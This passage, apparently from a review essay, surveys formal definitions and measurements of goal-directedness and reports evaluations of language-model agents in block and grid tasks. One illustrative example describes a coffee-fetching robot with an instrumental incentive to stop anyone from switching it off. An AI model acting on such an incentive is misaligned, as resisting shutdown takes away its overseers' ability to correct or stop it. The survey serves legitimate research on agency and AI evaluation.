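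However, assuming a goal can also seem to predict the behaviour of things that have none. Suppose a rock is the right size to block a pipe. An observer who thinks the rock wants to stop the water will correctly predict that it stays where it is. A follower of Dennett can answer that physics predicts this just as well, so the goal adds nothing. But on that view, whether something has goals depends partly on what other descriptions the observer has. Researchers have since proposed more exact tests. Some change the system's circumstances and look for a change in behaviour, while others calculate how much assuming a goal improves the prediction.

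### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may block a pipe well, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

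The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and ends up on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70. The experimenter changes how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is likely to be, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

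| What changes | Chance of cheese heading right | Chance of cheese heading left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse lands where it meant to with probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left after either change alone. It would keep going right if the experimenter made both changes together, so they have to make only one change at a time.

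Similar experiments can separate the mouse's end from its means. The mouse cares about the ice only because the mouse's position determines whether it gets cheese. If the experimenter breaks that link, for example by handing out cheese at random, changes in the ice should no longer affect what the mouse does. To test whether a variable is an end, the experimenter cuts off its effects. If the agent still responds to changes in how the variable comes about, the variable counts as an end. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. A model without the cheese would treat the mouse's position as the end.

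The thermostat is a borderline case. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, whereas the finished policy generally stays the same.

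Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into how simple agents get their goal-directedness from whatever creates them. However, a stone plug considered together with the mason who cut it would pass the test in the same way, and in that case it seems more natural to say that only the mason has a goal. It is harder to say that only the training process has a goal, because it passes the test without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. The test shows that something in the combined system responds to consequences, but not which part has the goal.

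### Intended means and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of experiment to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an act if some other act would be just as good for the agent, provided that other act were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

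In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, the trouble and risk of starting the fire are worth −1, and he doesn't care about the car. Setting the fire is then worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing is worth 0. The test is whether doing nothing would be worth at least 5 if the outcome were guaranteed.

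| Outcome guaranteed without Bob's fire | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob receives the payment | 10 | Yes |
| The garage burns down and the insurer pays | 10 − 4 = 6 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 0 | No |

Bob intends the garage to burn down, even though he would rather keep it, because its burning down is his means of getting the money. He doesn't intend the destruction of the car, which is a side effect, even if he is certain it will happen. For the same reason, the dental patient whose case was a problem for the planning logics doesn't intend the pain, although she is sure that her filling will hurt.

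An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues connect intention with an earlier formal definition of such goals, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over an outcome if influencing that outcome, separately from the other effects of its decision, would matter to the agent. A robot that fetches coffee has to obtain beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If someone guaranteed that the robot would stay on, it could skip the last step, so staying on is an instrumental goal.

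Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if there is a causal path from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility. Instrumental control incentives require the same path, but an agent can have such an incentive without intending the outcome. If Bob disliked destroying the car, he would gain from being able to spare it while still burning the garage, so he would have an incentive to control what happened to it. But he wouldn't intend to destroy it, because he would still want to burn the garage even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

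Sometimes no single outcome explains an act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but none of these would be enough alone. Suppose each is worth 2 and the gift costs 3, so giving is worth 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 2, but if she were guaranteed two, it would be worth 4. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes whose guarantee would remove the reason to act, and count an outcome as intended if it belongs to one. Each of Alice's benefits belongs to such a pair, but the newsletter she receives from the charity does not. Oddly, with these numbers she intends any two of the benefits together but not all three, which violates Roy's requirement that intentions combine.

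Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intend to kill his uncle in this way.

Since an observer usually cannot inspect such beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to agents trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went on to the end of the level, so the coin alone did not explain its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

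The behavioural version matches the original definition only if the agent is optimal under every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. An agent that acts from habit might keep watering plants that no longer need it, and the observer would then wrongly conclude that the agent had never intended the plants to grow.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system approximately pursues a given utility function than by guessing uniformly among its options.

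An agent can pursue a goal well or badly, so the measure considers every level of success that the agent could have. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single choice, such a policy takes act a with probability

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(b))

where the sum runs over all the available acts b. If β is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best act more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the observed behaviour best. If there are n options, the score is

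max over β of the average of log P(a), minus log(1/n)

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.9, so the average log probability is 0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1 = −0.325. Uniform guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

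| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 |
| Always | 0.69 |

Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, as it should if the unit of utility is arbitrary. The score is 0 for any goal the system cannot affect. It does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance, since a mouse that runs away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for avoidance.

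The score is interpreted as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to four, the best policy's score fell, because doing well became easier and so gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its score remained high when measured against a narrower utility function that rewarded only those squares.

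A thermostat that always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one would get the maximum score of 0.69 for comfort, even though the thermostat, considered on its own, fails the causal test. The score is based on rooms where the heater produces heat, and there the goal of comfort perfectly predicts what the thermostat does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change with circumstances, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from those that only happen to fit the behaviour.

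The measure also does not reliably separate ends from means. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. An observer therefore need not wait a week for evidence, but would have to break the link between tomorrow's result and next week's to find out whether the agent wants tomorrow's result for its own sake.

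The choice of variables also matters here. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the acts it performs, so the measure faces the same charge of emptiness as utility theory. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the mouse's final position. But the system may pursue something that nobody thought to include, so a low score is weak evidence that it has no goals.

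### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, now an old model. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change meant that, by the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended an ambulance to be on its way.

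The method can mislead because telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed also changes its input in other ways, and those changes may be what alters its answer. In another of their conversations, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous. Taken literally, though, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

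A low score on a task can mean that a model lacks either the ability or the drive to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to pick two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate the model's measuring ability, the researchers first asked it only to find the height of one block. They then simulated the towers that a model with errors of that size would build. If random towers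 average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17 and the model's own towers average 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

Other tasks included dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building such towers while the program randomly changed 20 per cent of the model's actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Most models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and said it should probably measure again, but proceeded without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

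All eight models are now out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the method was measuring something stable, though it is less clear what. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead of the one in its instructions.

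*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved one step at a time through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid. On average, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

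Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test with only the locked door would not have revealed this tendency, because fetching the key there helped the model reach the goal.

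To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity. The map identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Like the woman who mixes petrol with tonic because she believes it is gin, the model may have chosen those moves sensibly, given how it represented the grid.

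That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will fit an inaccurate map by chance. Averaged over the grid sizes, the real grid also accounted for 86.9 per cent of the model's moves, compared with 82.5 per cent for the map. The map did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed it several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. The model's choices changed only when they altered its activity in every layer at once. They have therefore not established that the model uses the map they reconstructed.

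### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether it tests behaviour or looks for goals inside a system.

Some of their cases against behavioural tests are technical. If the grid has no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy does equally well, so an observer cannot tell a mouse that wants the outcome from one that wanders at random. These cases are a minor problem for MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure gives them a score of 0, which they interpret as a lack of evidence.

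A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now, or to take the cheese before another mouse does. Goals also become hard to measure when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the other to do. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

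Goals are also hard to read from a system's internals, because two systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal arrangements. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. A mouse can search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, just as an astronaut can be on her way to Venus while thinking of it as the Evening Star.

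They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a particular model, not a property of the system itself. They think this follows from Dennett's view, in which several attributions of goals can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. Anyone who starts from his view and then claims to have measured a system's real goals is no longer using "goal" in his sense.

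The best reply is that the result depends on the model but is not therefore subjective. Kenton and colleagues compare choosing variables to choosing a frame of reference. A train's speed also depends on the frame, but two people who use the same frame should get the same answer. Likewise, once observers agree on the variables and the changes to make, whether the mouse changes direction is a factual question.

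Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse also describe experiments. An observer can swap the cheese for another piece, feed the mouse first or remove its rival, and each result rules out some descriptions of the mouse's goal. Similarly, the observer who saw the fox fetch the ladder could narrow down how much the fox valued the grapes, but not find the exact value. There will always be some descriptions that nobody has yet told apart, and the differences between them can matter. In the first CoinRun levels, reaching the coin meant reaching the end of the level, and the difference between these goals appeared only when someone moved the coin.

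The experiment with 1,000 networks is good evidence against a universal detector that reads a goal from any network's weights, but weaker evidence against studying one system at a time. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map and some of the next moves from a single model's activity. However, the prompt had specified the destination. Their results show where the model located that destination and how it would move, but do not settle whether the model had the goal of reaching it.

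Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. For studying goal-directedness itself, they recommend realistic simulations with many agents, in which researchers watch for features such as persistence without first attributing a goal. Such simulations could reveal behaviour that a small grid would not, but a researcher who reports that an agent persisted despite obstacles still has to say what it was persisting in, which requires describing its goal.
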